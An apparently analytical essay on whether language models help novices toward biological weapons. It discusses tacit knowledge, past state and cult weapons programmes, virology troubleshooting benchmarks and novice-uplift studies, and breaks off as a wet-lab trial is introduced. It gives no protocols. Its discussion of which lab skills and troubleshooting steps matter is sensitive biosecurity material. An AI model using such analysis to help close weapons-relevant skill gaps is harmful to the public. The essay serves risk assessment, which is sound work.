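The most serious objection is that the person asking for help may lack the skill to use it. Ouagrham-Gormley argues that users without some initial skill can't judge whether a model's guidance is right. Experiments have found critical errors in AI-generated protocols and troubleshooting advice, and she says a non-expert would not spot them. She also argues that even perfect advice doesn't give people laboratory skills or the judgement to adapt it to local conditions. A beginner may also be unable to describe what went wrong, because that requires knowing which details matter.

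Medicine offers a harmless parallel. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 British adults descriptions of medical problems and asked what the condition might be and what to do. Some participants consulted one of three models, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches or their own knowledge. When given the full descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People using the same models did so less than 35% of the time, which was worse than the control group.

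The models mentioned a relevant condition in only about 66% to 73% of the conversations, partly because users left out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only some of the necessary information. Users then often failed to pick out the right suggestion from those the model had offered. Someone with a failed experiment could make both mistakes.

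However, the models were older, and the participants were reading about an imaginary patient and never found out whether their answer was right. In a laboratory, bad advice usually leads to another failure, which gives the person a reason to doubt it. That helps only someone who notices the failure and can try again, so this reply depends on the same assumptions as the five-step example.

A beginner who struggles to describe a problem can show the model a picture instead. SecureBio suggests that a student can now describe a failed experiment, show an image and get guidance comparable to a senior colleague's. Laboratory evidence for this is thin. In Hong and colleagues' trial, 60% of participants given access to models uploaded images, but those who uploaded more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, the one task with enough successes to analyse. Struggling participants may have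 uploaded more images, so this doesn't show that images are useless.

Models also make mistakes about physical objects. During preparations for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that handled video and audio confidently told volunteers to press a red button on a device that didn't have one. A beginner can catch that mistake by looking at the device. Plausible mistakes are more worrying because a beginner can't see anything that would reveal them.

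A good adviser can also ask for what the user has left out. In 7 of those 16 incomplete conversations, Bean and colleagues found that the user added symptoms later, sometimes because the model had asked. A model that asked more and better questions would presumably recover more. SecureBio concedes that asking a detailed troubleshooting question takes some expertise, but argues that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can bring a novice to the point of getting stuck. That argument is reasonable when a failure is obvious, but weaker when the novice mistakes a bad result for a good one and so has no reason to ask for help.

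Novices might still try to check a model's answers by comparing several models. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, 83% of the novices with models tried to verify the answers, and 52% expressed uncertainty when comparing different models. They questioned the answers but judged them poorly, and were right only about 45% of the time when they said they were completely confident. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence than agreement between independent experts, since the models have learned from much of the same text and may share its errors.

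The same study suggests that the objection may matter less as models improve. The models often did better alone than novices did using them, and novices who deferred to them more tended to score higher. Someone who can't tell good advice from bad does well to follow a model that is nearly always right, and trying to check its advice may do more harm than good. With a reliable model, beginners' ability to describe their problems and carry out the advice matters more than their ability to judge it.

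Correcting errors may also have mattered more than explaining. An automated analysis of the written responses found large corrections of mistakes 37 percentage points more often among people with models, with an uncertainty range of about 6 to 67 points. Independent explanation and research didn't change significantly. However, only 12% of participants rated error detection as the most useful help they got. None of them did laboratory work, so this is evidence for checking answers and plans, and it doesn't show that a model can diagnose a failed experiment.

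The objection is much weaker for people who already have laboratory skills, because they can describe a failure, recognise implausible advice, and are likely to get more from each retry. Ouagrham-Gormley herself accepts that models may help experts diagnose problems, though the experts would still have to test the answers at the bench. Brent and McKelvey also argue, in an early version of *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (2025), that existing tests overlook what models add for both skilled people and beginners. If troubleshooting is the main contribution, the novices studied in most of the experiments may not be the people who gain most from it.

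## The view that neither overcomes the obstacles that stopped past programmes

Government weapons programmes employed many people with laboratory skills and gave them money, documents and time, but most programmes still fell far short of their goals. A third group of researchers concludes from this that neither instructions nor troubleshooting help would make much difference, because advice doesn't solve the problems that made those programmes fail.

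Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, set out this view in a 2012 article in the journal *International Security* and in a 2014 book, *Barriers to Bioweapons*. She and a colleague had interviewed former scientists, technicians and managers from the American and Soviet biological weapons programmes. She concluded that materials, equipment and documents are fairly easy to get, but specialised knowledge is hard to build up, pass to the people who need it and retain. Success at this, she argued, depends on how leaders organise and manage the work.

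### Why organisation matters so much

She argues that the main obstacle for a nuclear programme is getting fissile material, which then behaves predictably, whereas living organisms change and respond to their surroundings and to how people handle them. Problems therefore arise at every stage, and people learn to solve them mainly by working with the particular organism. In the Hear This Idea interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*, she explains that experience with one organism is little help with another, so a group that fails and switches to a different one has to start learning again.

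No single person has all the experience a programme needs. Her book divides the work into five stages, from laboratory research to a finished weapon. Each stage has its own specialists, and in practice the work goes back and forth between stages. Some of the knowledge belongs to individuals, some belongs to teams, and some lies in an organisation's habits. She writes in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* that when a team breaks up, its members keep their own skills, but what they knew together tends to disappear.

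This led her to change her mind about a Western policy. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments paid former weapons scientists to stay at their old institutes so that they wouldn't sell their skills abroad. She had thought this sensible, but she now thinks that where the important knowledge belonged to teams, keeping the teams together helped to preserve it.

Teams learn well when people work near each other, can admit mistakes, and have steady funding and leaders who set realistic goals. Secrecy harms almost all of these conditions. The leaders of an illegal programme divide it into compartments so that nobody can betray the whole, and a scientist may then not know that a colleague elsewhere has solved the same problem. Leaders also appoint people they trust, who may not be good at the job. When they fear a search, they stop work, move equipment or destroy records, and unrecorded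 know-how can be lost. Ouagrham-Gormley thinks that the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which bans these weapons, has done a lot of good despite having no inspectors, because it has driven programmes underground, where they work badly.

Kathleen Vogel, who worked with her on the interviews, studies how analysts judge the threat. New Books Network's *Kathleen M. Vogel, Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* describes two frames that Vogel contrasts in her book. In the "biotech revolution" frame, which she finds dominant among US analysts, the danger spreads with the technology. Her own "biosocial frame" emphasizes the social setting in which people develop weapons. According to Patel's write-up of her 2013 talk, Vogel thinks analysts concentrate on written knowledge and forget the tacit knowledge that people need to use it.

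One of Vogel's cases is a well-known virology experiment that seemed to need only public information and commercial supplies. She found that it depended on a manual technique that schools teach but few people do well. A visiting researcher learned to do it during about a year in the laboratory, but he couldn't get it to work when he went home to Belgium. He already had instruction from the best people available, and he needed to troubleshoot by finding out what was different about his own laboratory.

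The first atomic bomb also took more engineering than physicists expected, according to the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi. They write in The Independent that the physicist Edward Teller recalled being advised not to join Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, because the job would be too easy. The laboratory ended up with several thousand staff, many of them engaged in that engineering. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995), MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if designers stopped work and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important but qualified sense have been "uninvented". Anyone who wanted them back would have to do something closer to reinventing than copying.

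Even good documents can save little time. Soviet physicists received details of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but Ouagrham-Gormley says that they still had to validate these instructions by repeating the calculations and laboratory work.

### Five programmes

Her book compares five programmes. The American one was legal while it lasted, and the other four operated largely or wholly in secret. The spending figures and durations below are hers.

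| Programme | Duration | Spending | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | About 60 years | About $35 billion | Several working weapons, but none from the genetic engineering that was its main aim for the last two decades |
| United States | 27 years | About $700 million | A small arsenal of bombs that did not satisfy the military |
| Iraq | 20 years | Over $80 million in the last five years | Ineffective bombs |
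| South Africa | 12 years | Over $30 million | Poisons for assassinations |
| Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult | 6 years | About $10 million | No known human casualties from its biological attacks |

The Soviet programme employed thousands of people at hundreds of sites. The clearest evidence about written knowledge comes from Stepnogorsk, a plant in Kazakhstan that was supposed to produce a weapon designed at a Russian institute. The plant received samples and about 400 pages of documents, but its staff tried for two years and failed. Even after the designers came to work alongside them, adapting the process to the site took three more years of experiment and testing, and the resulting weapon was different from the original. The staff of the plant that was to produce a second Soviet weapon also failed until its designers came to help.

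Expert scientists also had to learn weapons work. Vector, a Soviet institute founded in the 1970s, recruited excellent virologists and had a famous specialist as its director. Its scientists spent about five years learning it, even though experienced weapons scientists from another institute were training them. American scientists, who had nobody to learn from, told Ouagrham-Gormley that they took about two decades to feel they knew enough.

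Soviet leaders struggled to find out what was going wrong. Rigid plans and harsh penalties encouraged staff to fake results. Secrecy rules kept staff in different parts of the programme from sharing information, and the KGB and the Communist Party had representatives in every facility. Some directors worked around these constraints and made real progress, but the programme was so fragmented that their advances did not spread.

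Iraq's programme had about 100 people. Most had advanced theoretical training but no experience of weapons work, so they could presumably follow the published science. But their specialities often didn't match the work, and the government replaced competent scientists with people loyal to the regime. Penalties for failure were severe here too, and staff reported false results to avoid them.

South Africa's programme was also small, and its scientists had similar training to Iraq's. It had the opposite problem with its leaders, who left it alone. Its director, Wouter Basson, used this freedom to enrich himself, and a dentist ran one of the facilities because of his loyalty to Basson. Nobody above Basson checked the work, so news of a failure was unlikely to reach anyone who would act on it.

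Aum Shinrikyo had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995, but around a dozen members of its inner circle carried out the attacks. Ordinary members helped, often without knowing what they were working on. Much of what outsiders know about the cult's biological work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which drew on interviews and correspondence with former leaders. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, a summary by Bleek, who worked on the early stages of that study, reports that the head of the biological work had a degree in agricultural and veterinary medicine and had gone on to doctoral studies in virology. He could therefore follow published research, but he lacked practical experience with bacteria, which the cult was trying to use.

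The cult had many signs that its biological weapons didn't work. Tests on mice showed no effect, a member who fell into a tank was unharmed, and several attempted attacks went unnoticed. Its leaders seem never to have established why. They began mass production without evidence that the earlier stages had succeeded, and according to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), they often exaggerated their progress to please the cult's founder, Shoko Asahara. In 1990 police arrested three leaders over a land purchase. The police knew nothing of the weapons, but the cult feared a raid and dismantled its facilities. It resumed the biological work in 1992.

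### Failures of diagnosis and failures of management

Some of these obstacles were technical questions that somebody had to answer, and others were conditions that stopped people from asking questions or using the answers. A language model can at best help with the first kind, by supplying answers.

The problem at Stepnogorsk was mostly one of diagnosis. The staff had very detailed instructions but still needed years of troubleshooting to find out why the process didn't work at that site. People often cite the case as evidence against AI's importance, but it supports the view that troubleshooting adds more than instructions. It is much weaker evidence that a text adviser could have done the troubleshooting, because the plant's helpers had made the original weapon and were in the same room, and even they needed three years.

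Aum's chemical and biological programmes had the same founder and the same need for secrecy, and both were badly run, yet the chemical programme made a nerve agent that, by CNAS's count, killed 20 people in two attacks. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the 2011 study, attributed the difference partly to the kind of skill involved. He said a suitably trained chemist could follow a recipe, whereas growing bacteria took "a hands-on feel". The programmes also needed different equipment and materials, which may explain some of the difference. But since bad management and secrecy didn't stop the chemical programme, they can't fully explain why the biological one failed.

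The dismissal of competent Iraqi scientists and Basson's self-enrichment were failures of management. Neither programme's leader was short of scientific advice. False reporting was also a management failure, though it looks like a problem of validation because a hidden failure affects the next stage in the same way as an unnoticed one. A model that pointed out the failure would be telling the person who hid it something they already knew.

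Compartmentalisation is harder to classify, because a Soviet scientist's technical question could go unanswered as a result of a management decision. A model might help here, since it can answer questions from many fields without the scientist having to know who else is involved. The historians would reply that an isolated scientist often lacks information specific to the programme, such as why another team made a particular choice or what happened to an earlier batch. A model can't provide this information unless someone gives it to the model, and a secret programme tries to make sure that nobody knows enough to do so.

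The five-step example from the previous section can show how management limits what advice can add. Suppose a separate team handles each step, and good advice raises each team's chance of success from 50% to 87.5%, as three well-judged tries did before. The project now also depends on four successful handovers between teams.

| Chance that each handover works | Project succeeds without advice | Project succeeds with advice | Gain |
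|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3% | 51% | 48 points |
| 50% | 0.2% | 3.2% | 3 points |

The ratio is about 16 in both rows, because bad handovers cut both chances by the same proportion. The claim that neither kind of help matters much is therefore best read as a claim about percentage points. An organisation that loses half of its work at each handover gains little from excellent advice, even though an experiment on any one of its teams would show a large uplift.

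A person working alone avoids the obstacle of handovers but has to master every stage, which Ouagrham-Gormley thinks is impossible because no individual can hold all the kinds of knowledge involved.

### How much five programmes can prove

Five cases are very few, and only three of them were small and secret throughout. If every such programme had an even chance of success, three failures in a row would still happen one time in eight. The cases also aren't a random sample, because they include only programmes that investigators, defectors or former staff revealed. For Aum in particular, the causes of failure are still partly guesswork.

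The interviews may make weapons work look harder than it is. Ouagrham-Gormley asked a former Soviet scientist whether terrorists could make a particular weapon, and he said that of course they could. She then asked him to go through the process step by step. At each stage he thought of something else they would need to know, and he concluded that it wasn't so simple. The same thing happened with Americans. This is a good way to correct an expert's overconfidence, but most projects, including ones that people finish all the time, look daunting once someone has listed everything that could go wrong.

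Four scholars reviewed Ouagrham-Gormley's book in *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016). They admired it, but one of them, Jacques Hymans, objected that it never clearly defines success. Ouagrham-Gormley replied by pointing to a footnote, which says that a working weapon must be able to cause mass casualties when delivered. By that definition the United States and the Soviet Union succeeded, and the other three programmes failed.

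The book's conclusion depends heavily on this definition. Hymans noted that South Africa's programme was assigned to make assassination weapons and did so, and that death squads used them extensively. The definition also excludes a religious group's crude 1984 attack in Oregon, which Ouagrham-Gormley left out because the group meant to cause only local contamination. So the book is evidence about the obstacles to weapons of mass destruction, but much weaker evidence about smaller attacks, which are presumably easier.

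Hymans's most worrying example is an accidental release from a Soviet weapons facility in Sverdlovsk in 1979. He wrote that it might have killed tens of thousands of people if the wind had been blowing towards the city, and the programme needed years more to produce a weapon that met its own standards. Ouagrham-Gormley replied that the accident involved an unfinished product, not a weapon. She is right about the terms, but the accident still suggests that a programme can become very dangerous before it succeeds by military standards. Armies want weapons that are predictable and don't harm their own troops, but a terrorist group may not care about either.

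The other main objection is that the programmes were so badly run that their failure is weak evidence of how difficult the work is. Alexander Montgomery, another of the reviewers, wondered how the Soviet programme ever produced anything useful, and thought this made it a poor test of whether genetic engineering could yield new weapons. Luca, who conducted the Hear This Idea interview, worried that the next group might have a better manager. Ouagrham-Gormley answered that secrecy itself makes leaders choose loyalty over competence, so bad management isn't just bad luck. This is plausible for a large programme, but three or four friends who trust each other and happen to have the right skills might avoid the problem.

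The American programme is the best evidence for Ouagrham-Gormley's view. It could recruit from leading universities, and for most of its existence no treaty forced it to hide, yet it took 27 years to build a small arsenal. She blames divided control, poor coordination and low priority, which are ordinary problems in a large government project. That suggests the work is hard even without a dictator or cult leader in charge. She doesn't claim that building such weapons is impossible. When Montgomery asked why governments shouldn't let their enemies waste money on trying, she replied that "what is unachievable in one context may be achievable in another".

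The Aum study also has evidence for both sides. Bleek thinks the cult's failures owed as much to bungling as to the inherent difficulty of the work, and that later groups may be less inept. But he also thinks that if the cult had overcome the first obstacle, several others would have stopped it. When each of several obstacles is enough to stop a project, its failure can't show which mattered most, and removing one might not have changed the outcome.

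Aum's persistence is more directly relevant to troubleshooting. Amodei's doubt about the patience of disturbed individuals doesn't fit this group, which returned to biological weapons after repeated failures over several years. Bleek describes trial and error, with attempts at correction, and warns that failed attacks may come before more successful ones. Danzig said at the study's launch that it was "striking that they kept coming back to this". Aum could see that its attacks had failed but doesn't seem to have learned much from them, so the extra attempts helped little.

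The record suggests that such attacks are rare partly because they are difficult, since Aum and Iraq tried hard and failed. Choice may be another reason. Philip Egert, a reviewer with a long career in weapons design and policy, argues that most terrorist groups would not spend years on a weapon that may never work when cheap conventional ones do. If he is right, few groups have tried to overcome the obstacles, and the small number of attacks makes those obstacles look harder than they are.

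Beliefs about difficulty may affect that choice. Ouagrham-Gormley quotes Ayman al-Zawahiri, then al-Qaeda's deputy leader, as saying that the group considered biological weapons because its enemies kept saying how easy they were to make. Asahara, after his failures, suspected that the Americans were exaggerating how easy it was to mislead groups like his. This gives some support to the instructions view, which assumes that more people would start if the task looked manageable. A model could have that effect by making the work seem easy, whether or not it actually helped.

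### SecureBio's spectrum of skills

In October 2026, Jia and colleagues at SecureBio replied that this line of argument treats "tacit knowledge" as a single barrier, when the term covers skills of very different difficulty. They say people learn manual techniques, such as handling small volumes of liquid or keeping things sterile, in days with supervision and weeks without. Carrying out a procedure in the right order and on time takes weeks to months. Optimising procedures and diagnosing undocumented failures come much later. The hardest skill is expert judgement, which they think is often what the literature on tacit knowledge is about.

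They accept that expert judgement is a real barrier for a novice, but argue that critics use it to make ordinary laboratory work look harder than it is. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022. Each year some 7,500 students enter iGEM, a competition in which teams engineer living systems, and amateurs work in community laboratories or at home. Jia and colleagues say basic skills spread so easily because training materials are widely available, people become competent within weeks and many procedures tolerate mistakes.

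All this is good evidence that many people can learn basic laboratory work. The more important claim is that the simplest route to causing harm requires only those skills, and that a dangerous result does not require some of the judgement that experts value. The number of graduates has no bearing on that claim, which is hard to examine in public because a detailed defence of it would be a guide to causing harm. Students also have teachers, classmates and suppliers who can answer questions openly, which a secret project lacks.

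The historians have a fair answer to the charge that they see only one barrier. Ouagrham-Gormley's book distinguishes between novices, people with relevant academic training and people with weapons experience, and expects each group to learn at a different speed. Her examples also come from the hard end of SecureBio's spectrum. The virologists at Vector knew how to handle liquids and still needed five years. The spectrum ranks skills that one person can learn, so it does not cover her central claim that teams have to combine their knowledge across stages.

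Programmes that tried to mass-produce weapons and deliver them on a battlefield needed many stages and large teams. If SecureBio is right that a much simpler project could be dangerous, most of what went wrong in the Soviet Union or Iraq is irrelevant. The two sides largely agree about which skills are hard to learn, but disagree about how many of them a dangerous project requires. The historical programmes can't settle that, because none of the five was a modern attempt at the simplest project.

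Since the 1980s, people have predicted that each new tool would let untrained users make biological weapons. Ouagrham-Gormley also argues that these predictions keep failing because new tools bring new problems that take expertise to solve. A former student of hers found that even the PCR machine, a standard device for copying DNA, automates only one part of the job. Users of commercial laboratory kits ask each other for help online, and a fix that worked for one often doesn't work for another.

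This is a reasonable warning against hype, but it may not carry over well to language models, because a model can at least try to help someone find out why a kit failed, which the kit itself can't do. Machines might also take over the manual work. Olvera's essay *Tacit Knowledge* largely sides with the historians, but even the most sceptical biosecurity experts she interviewed expected that general-purpose laboratory robots, guided by AI, could eventually make expertise easier to transfer. For now, she writes, automated laboratories are built for particular tasks, and each new one needs experts to set it up.

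In the Hear This Idea interview, Luca asked Ouagrham-Gormley what she would think of an automated assistant that could look at a dish of cells, say whether they were healthy and suggest what might have gone wrong. She doubted that a machine could capture that kind of judgement and thought a human would always have to be somewhere in the chain. Her doubt is about diagnosis and validation rather than management, and researchers can test it by giving models the results of failed experiments and comparing their answers with specialists' answers.

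## How well models diagnose failed experiments in written tests

SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built the best-known test of this kind, the Virology Capabilities Test (2025). Each question describes a piece of laboratory work with viruses, and the test-taker must work out what went wrong or what to do next. Sixty-eight experts, many recruited at a virology conference, submitted more than 500 questions based on their own laboratory experience. After reviewers edited the questions and people without expertise tried them, 322 remained, and 221 of those include an image.

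In the version that most developers use, each question comes with a list of statements, and an answer is correct only if it selects every true statement and no false one. SecureBio measured human performance by giving virologists questions matched to their own specialities, since an expert on one family of viruses may know little about another. The virologists had 15 to 30 minutes per question, could use anything except language models and colleagues, and scored 22% on average.

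OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025, scored 44%. It also did better than 94% of the experts when compared with each one on the questions that expert had answered. This comparison is more informative than the averages because it shows that o3 beat most specialists in their own areas, rather than scoring higher only because it had broader knowledge.

However, SecureBio tried its questions out on non-experts, which helped to remove those that a quick search would settle. This made the test harder, but it also left out the documented faults that people can look up. On an ordinary mix of laboratory failures, models probably add less to what people can find online than they do on these questions.

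To make ProtocolQA, the research organisation FutureHouse took common published protocols, planted a serious error in each, and described the result of following the faulty version. The original questions were multiple choice. For its own safety testing, OpenAI turned 108 of them into questions that need a short written answer, which it considers harder and more realistic. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI gave these questions to 19 scientists with doctorates and more than a year of laboratory experience. The median scientist scored 42%, and the group's consensus answers scored 54%.

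A planted error is easier to study than a real failure, but finding one may not require diagnosis. Someone who remembers the standard protocol can spot the change by reading, without thinking about the experiment's result. ProtocolQA therefore probably measures both troubleshooting and the ability to check a plan.

### Scores in late 2026

Models have continued to improve on the virology test, though not very fast. TakeOverBench's *Biological weapons development*, a public tracker, lists OpenAI's o1 at 35% in December 2024 and Claude Opus 4.5 at 48% in November 2025. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reported a score of 58%. Two months later, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reported 52% for Beam, which tied for third among 13 models.

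Small differences between these scores mean little. When Anthropic recently updated the software it uses to run the test, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 59% to 55% and Claude Mythos 5's rose from 56% to 59%, reversing their order. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes only modest differences between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 across its chemical and biological tests.

The all-or-nothing marking also makes the gap between models and experts look larger than it would if each statement were marked separately. The last column below shows the share of statements that people and models would have to judge correctly to get their published scores, assuming that every question had five statements and that they judged each one independently.

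| Who answered | Questions fully right | Single statements judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Blind guessing | 3% | 50% |
| Expert virologists | 22% | 74% |
| OpenAI o3 | 44% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 48% | 86% |
| Beam | 52% | 88% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 58% | 90% |

The last column is only a rough guide, because the real questions have different numbers of statements and judgements about the same experiment aren't independent. It suggests that o3 doubled the experts' score by judging individual statements correctly perhaps 11 percentage points more often, which is still a substantial lead. Strict marking may also be appropriate here, because one mistaken belief about a failed experiment can delay someone by weeks.

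Scores also depend on the version of the test. In August 2025 OpenAI was using 350 virology troubleshooting questions from SecureBio on which people averaged 40% rather than 22%, so a model's score is meaningful only when compared with the human result on the same version. Refusals can also distort scores. When SecureBio tested models on two related sets of questions, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5.4 refused between 35% and 90% of them but did very well on the rest. The refused questions may have been the harder ones, which would inflate the scores. To avoid this problem, Anthropic takes some of its scores from a version of the model without the usual training to refuse.

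Models do much worse on the open-answer ProtocolQA. In August 2025 every model OpenAI tested scored below the median scientist. In early 2026 its GPT-5.3 Codex reached 43.8%, just above the median but well below the consensus. Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of biological risk doesn't use ProtocolQA and relies on the virology test for this kind of knowledge. One reason may be that models had quickly approached perfect scores on most multiple-choice biology tests but not on the virology test, as Ho and Berg found in 2025.

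Oddly, models beat specialists by a wide margin on obscure virology problems but only match them on common protocols. This may be partly because experts know common protocols well. The test format could also matter a great deal. The virology test lists possible explanations, and the model has to recognise the right ones. On the open-answer version of ProtocolQA, the model has to come up with the explanation itself, as it would when helping someone with a failed experiment. If the format explains most of the difference, the virology scores overstate how well a model would troubleshoot in practice.

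### When a novice asks the questions

All these scores are for models answering alone. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* reports how beginners did with models. Ten people, mostly with degrees in subjects such as English, psychology and film, took the written tests, alternating between using the internet alone and using the internet plus several models from 2025. Another 47 people with scientific or technical backgrounds did longer computing and design tasks, each with or without models.

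Novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, so they were right roughly three and a half times as often. The researchers report that model users were 4.16 times as accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio, which is larger than the ratio of success rates unless success is rare.

On the virology test, novices scored 5% with the internet and 28% with models, compared with 22% for experts. The 5% is close to what random guessing would produce, so up to an hour and a half of searching barely helped them. On a similar test about human pathogens, novices scored 10% with the internet and 41% with models, compared with 31% for experts. On a test of general molecular biology techniques, experts scored 33% and novices with models scored 25%. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that had an expert score.

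The written-test results come from only ten people. Some participants in the study already had experience evaluating language models, so they may have used the models better than most beginners would. The researchers could not stop participants from using a chatbot elsewhere during the internet-only sessions, but any such use would have made the uplift look smaller.

The novices still did worse than the models they were using. They scored 28% on the virology test, while o3, which was available to them, scored 44%, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which received the largest share of their messages, scored 38%. The novices answered only 60 of the questions, so the comparison is approximate, but they also trailed the models on other tests. On molecular biology, the best model alone scored 49%, nearly twice the novices' score with help. The one clear exception was Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very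 hard short-answer questions from many fields, on which novices with models scored 28% and the best model alone scored 21%. However, a few participants had found some of those questions posted online, and the researchers stopped collecting data on that test early.

These results matter more than the model's own score for someone trying to troubleshoot. The novices could have pasted the whole written question into the chat, but they still lost accuracy when they had to choose which answer to believe.

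The researchers also had participants submit their best guess every 30 minutes, partly to find out when a model helps most. On most tests, scores rose during the session for people with models but hardly changed for people with only the internet. On the tests with lists of statements, people with models were closer to the right answer at every checkpoint, so some of the help came within the first half hour and more came later.

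Those records can't show whether models help more before a first attempt or after a failure, because they track the time a person spent on a question, not the stages of a project. A troubleshooting question begins after the experiment has failed, so the session includes no planning or second attempt. Participants could also stop once they had made no progress since the last checkpoint. Unless the researchers carried early finishers' answers forward, the later averages overrepresent people who were still improving.

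### Are models better at troubleshooting than at planning?

No study appears to have directly compared models' planning and troubleshooting knowledge by giving the same models and experts matched sets of both kinds of question. The existing comparisons are indirect, and their results conflict.

Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 two long virology tasks that involve designing a complete process, and it scored 81% and 87%. These scores aren't directly comparable with its 58% on the virology test because graders mark the design tasks on a different scale. Anthropic also compares them with an 80% threshold it chose itself instead of an expert score, so they don't show whether the model does better or worse than specialists.

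AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* also reports scores on a multiple-choice test of the theory behind weapons of mass destruction. Theory is closer to instructions than to troubleshooting, though it isn't quite planning. OpenAI's o1 scored about 87% on the theory test, and experts scored 60%. On the virology troubleshooting test, o1 scored 35% and experts 22%. Measured in points, o1's lead was larger on theory (27 points, against 13 on troubleshooting), but measured as a ratio, it was slightly larger on troubleshooting (about 1.6, against 1.5 on theory). The two tests also used different experts and marking.

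The most suggestive evidence comes from a multi-part virology design exercise, the one test in the novice study where models didn't help. Novices with models scored 53% and those with only the internet scored 58%, a difference that could easily be chance. This was also the only test where the researchers gave every participant the key scientific paper. They suspect that this made the exercise a matter of reading comprehension rather than finding information, so the models had little to add.

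That fits the earlier explanation of the planning studies, that models help mainly by finding and arranging published information. But only about 15 people did the exercise, the researchers accidentally left part of the task out of the participants' instructions, and the models had no access to the paper unless a participant supplied it. One small null result is weak evidence against the gains in Anthropic's planning trials.

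### Improving a procedure that already works

The evidence on optimisation is better than the evidence on diagnosis in one respect, because OpenAI tested a model's advice in a real laboratory. *Measuring AI's capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes the project, which OpenAI ran with Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. GPT-5 suggested changes to a common and harmless procedure for copying DNA. Scientists carried them out and uploaded the results, but otherwise gave as little help as possible. The final procedure produced 79 times as much correct product as the original from the same amount of starting material.

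Most of the improvement in that figure came from suggestions GPT-5 made without feedback, rather than from learning from results. For one of the two stages of the procedure it worked on, GPT-5 made 13 suggestions once, and the best gave a 36-fold improvement. For the other, it went through five rounds, proposing eight to ten variants each time, 44 in all, and seeing the best results before proposing more. When the scientists retested the leading variants, many did less well than they had at first, and the best one that held up improved the stage 2.6-fold.

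A single batch of suggestions, with the best one chosen by measurement, improved results far more than five rounds of feedback. This doesn't prove that feedback is worth little, since the second stage may have had more room for improvement. OpenAI also notes that its fixed prompts kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when refining the good ones might have worked better.

The study had no comparison group of scientists working without GPT-5 or of GPT-5 working without the results. The best variant on the first stage came from the fifth and last round, as one would expect if GPT-5 was learning, but this would have happened about one time in five even if it had learned nothing.

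OpenAI chose a procedure with a clear numerical measure of success and experiments that took only a day or two. The number of successful copies showed which change was best, so nobody had to notice that something was wrong or guess at the cause. Skilled people also did the handling. When a robot carried out one of GPT-5's improved versions, the relative improvement was 2.1-fold, close to the 2.4-fold people achieved, but the robot got only about a tenth as much product.

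### The part of troubleshooting that comes before the question

Every question describes a failure that someone has already noticed, so the tests measure the ability to diagnose failures but not the ability to notice them. In the five-step example, overlooking half of the failures removed most of the benefit of retrying.

Questions that include images narrow the gap between written tests and lab work a little. Ouagrham-Gormley doubted that a machine could look at a dish of cells and judge what was wrong, but models now do better than most specialists on questions about pictures of roughly this kind. However, an expert chose each picture because it showed something important. A beginner has to recognize that a dish is worth photographing, and may photograph the wrong thing.

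The questions also leave out failures that a laboratory never explained, which are presumably common, because each question needs a correct answer. Most questions require a single answer, whereas a person at the bench can try something small to narrow down the cause, as the baker did by stirring yeast into warm water. Choosing that next check well may be the most useful thing an adviser does. The test limited the experts too, since they had to work without colleagues or a laboratory, and with both they would surely have scored more than 22%.

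Other work with recent models suggests that good advice takes more than knowing the likely causes. Specialists who worked with Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic found that its plans were optimistic and that some of its figures were guesses. It readily revised its plans when challenged, but people who didn't know what to challenge carried the errors forward. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes Anthropic's finding that the next version, from November 2026, was still poorly calibrated about which technical details matter most. Much of troubleshooting is judging which details matter, and a question hardly tests that skill if an expert has already trimmed it to the relevant ones.

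High scores on these tests are therefore better evidence about trained users than about novices. SecureBio, which wrote the virology test, says in its *2025 in Review* that how scores translate into real-world risk is an open question. The tests also measure written answers rather than physical work.

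## What novices gained from a model in the laboratory

Beginners with models beat specialists on several written tests, but those tests didn't require them to carry out the advice. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit, tested beginners' practical work by putting 153 of them in a laboratory for eight weeks. Hong and colleagues reported the results in February 2026. The trial is the largest public one of its kind, and earlier hands-on studies were small pilots.

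### Eight weeks at the bench

The participants came from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of practical experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour lesson in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models and 76 to use only the internet. Participants attended 39 four-hour sessions and earned an hourly wage and a completion bonus.

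The models were the best that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI offered in mid-2025, without safety classifiers. Participants got newer models as the companies released them. The internet group used search engines, videos and textbooks on devices that blocked AI tools. Four people in that group later admitted to using AI once or occasionally, but excluding those four changed none of the conclusions.

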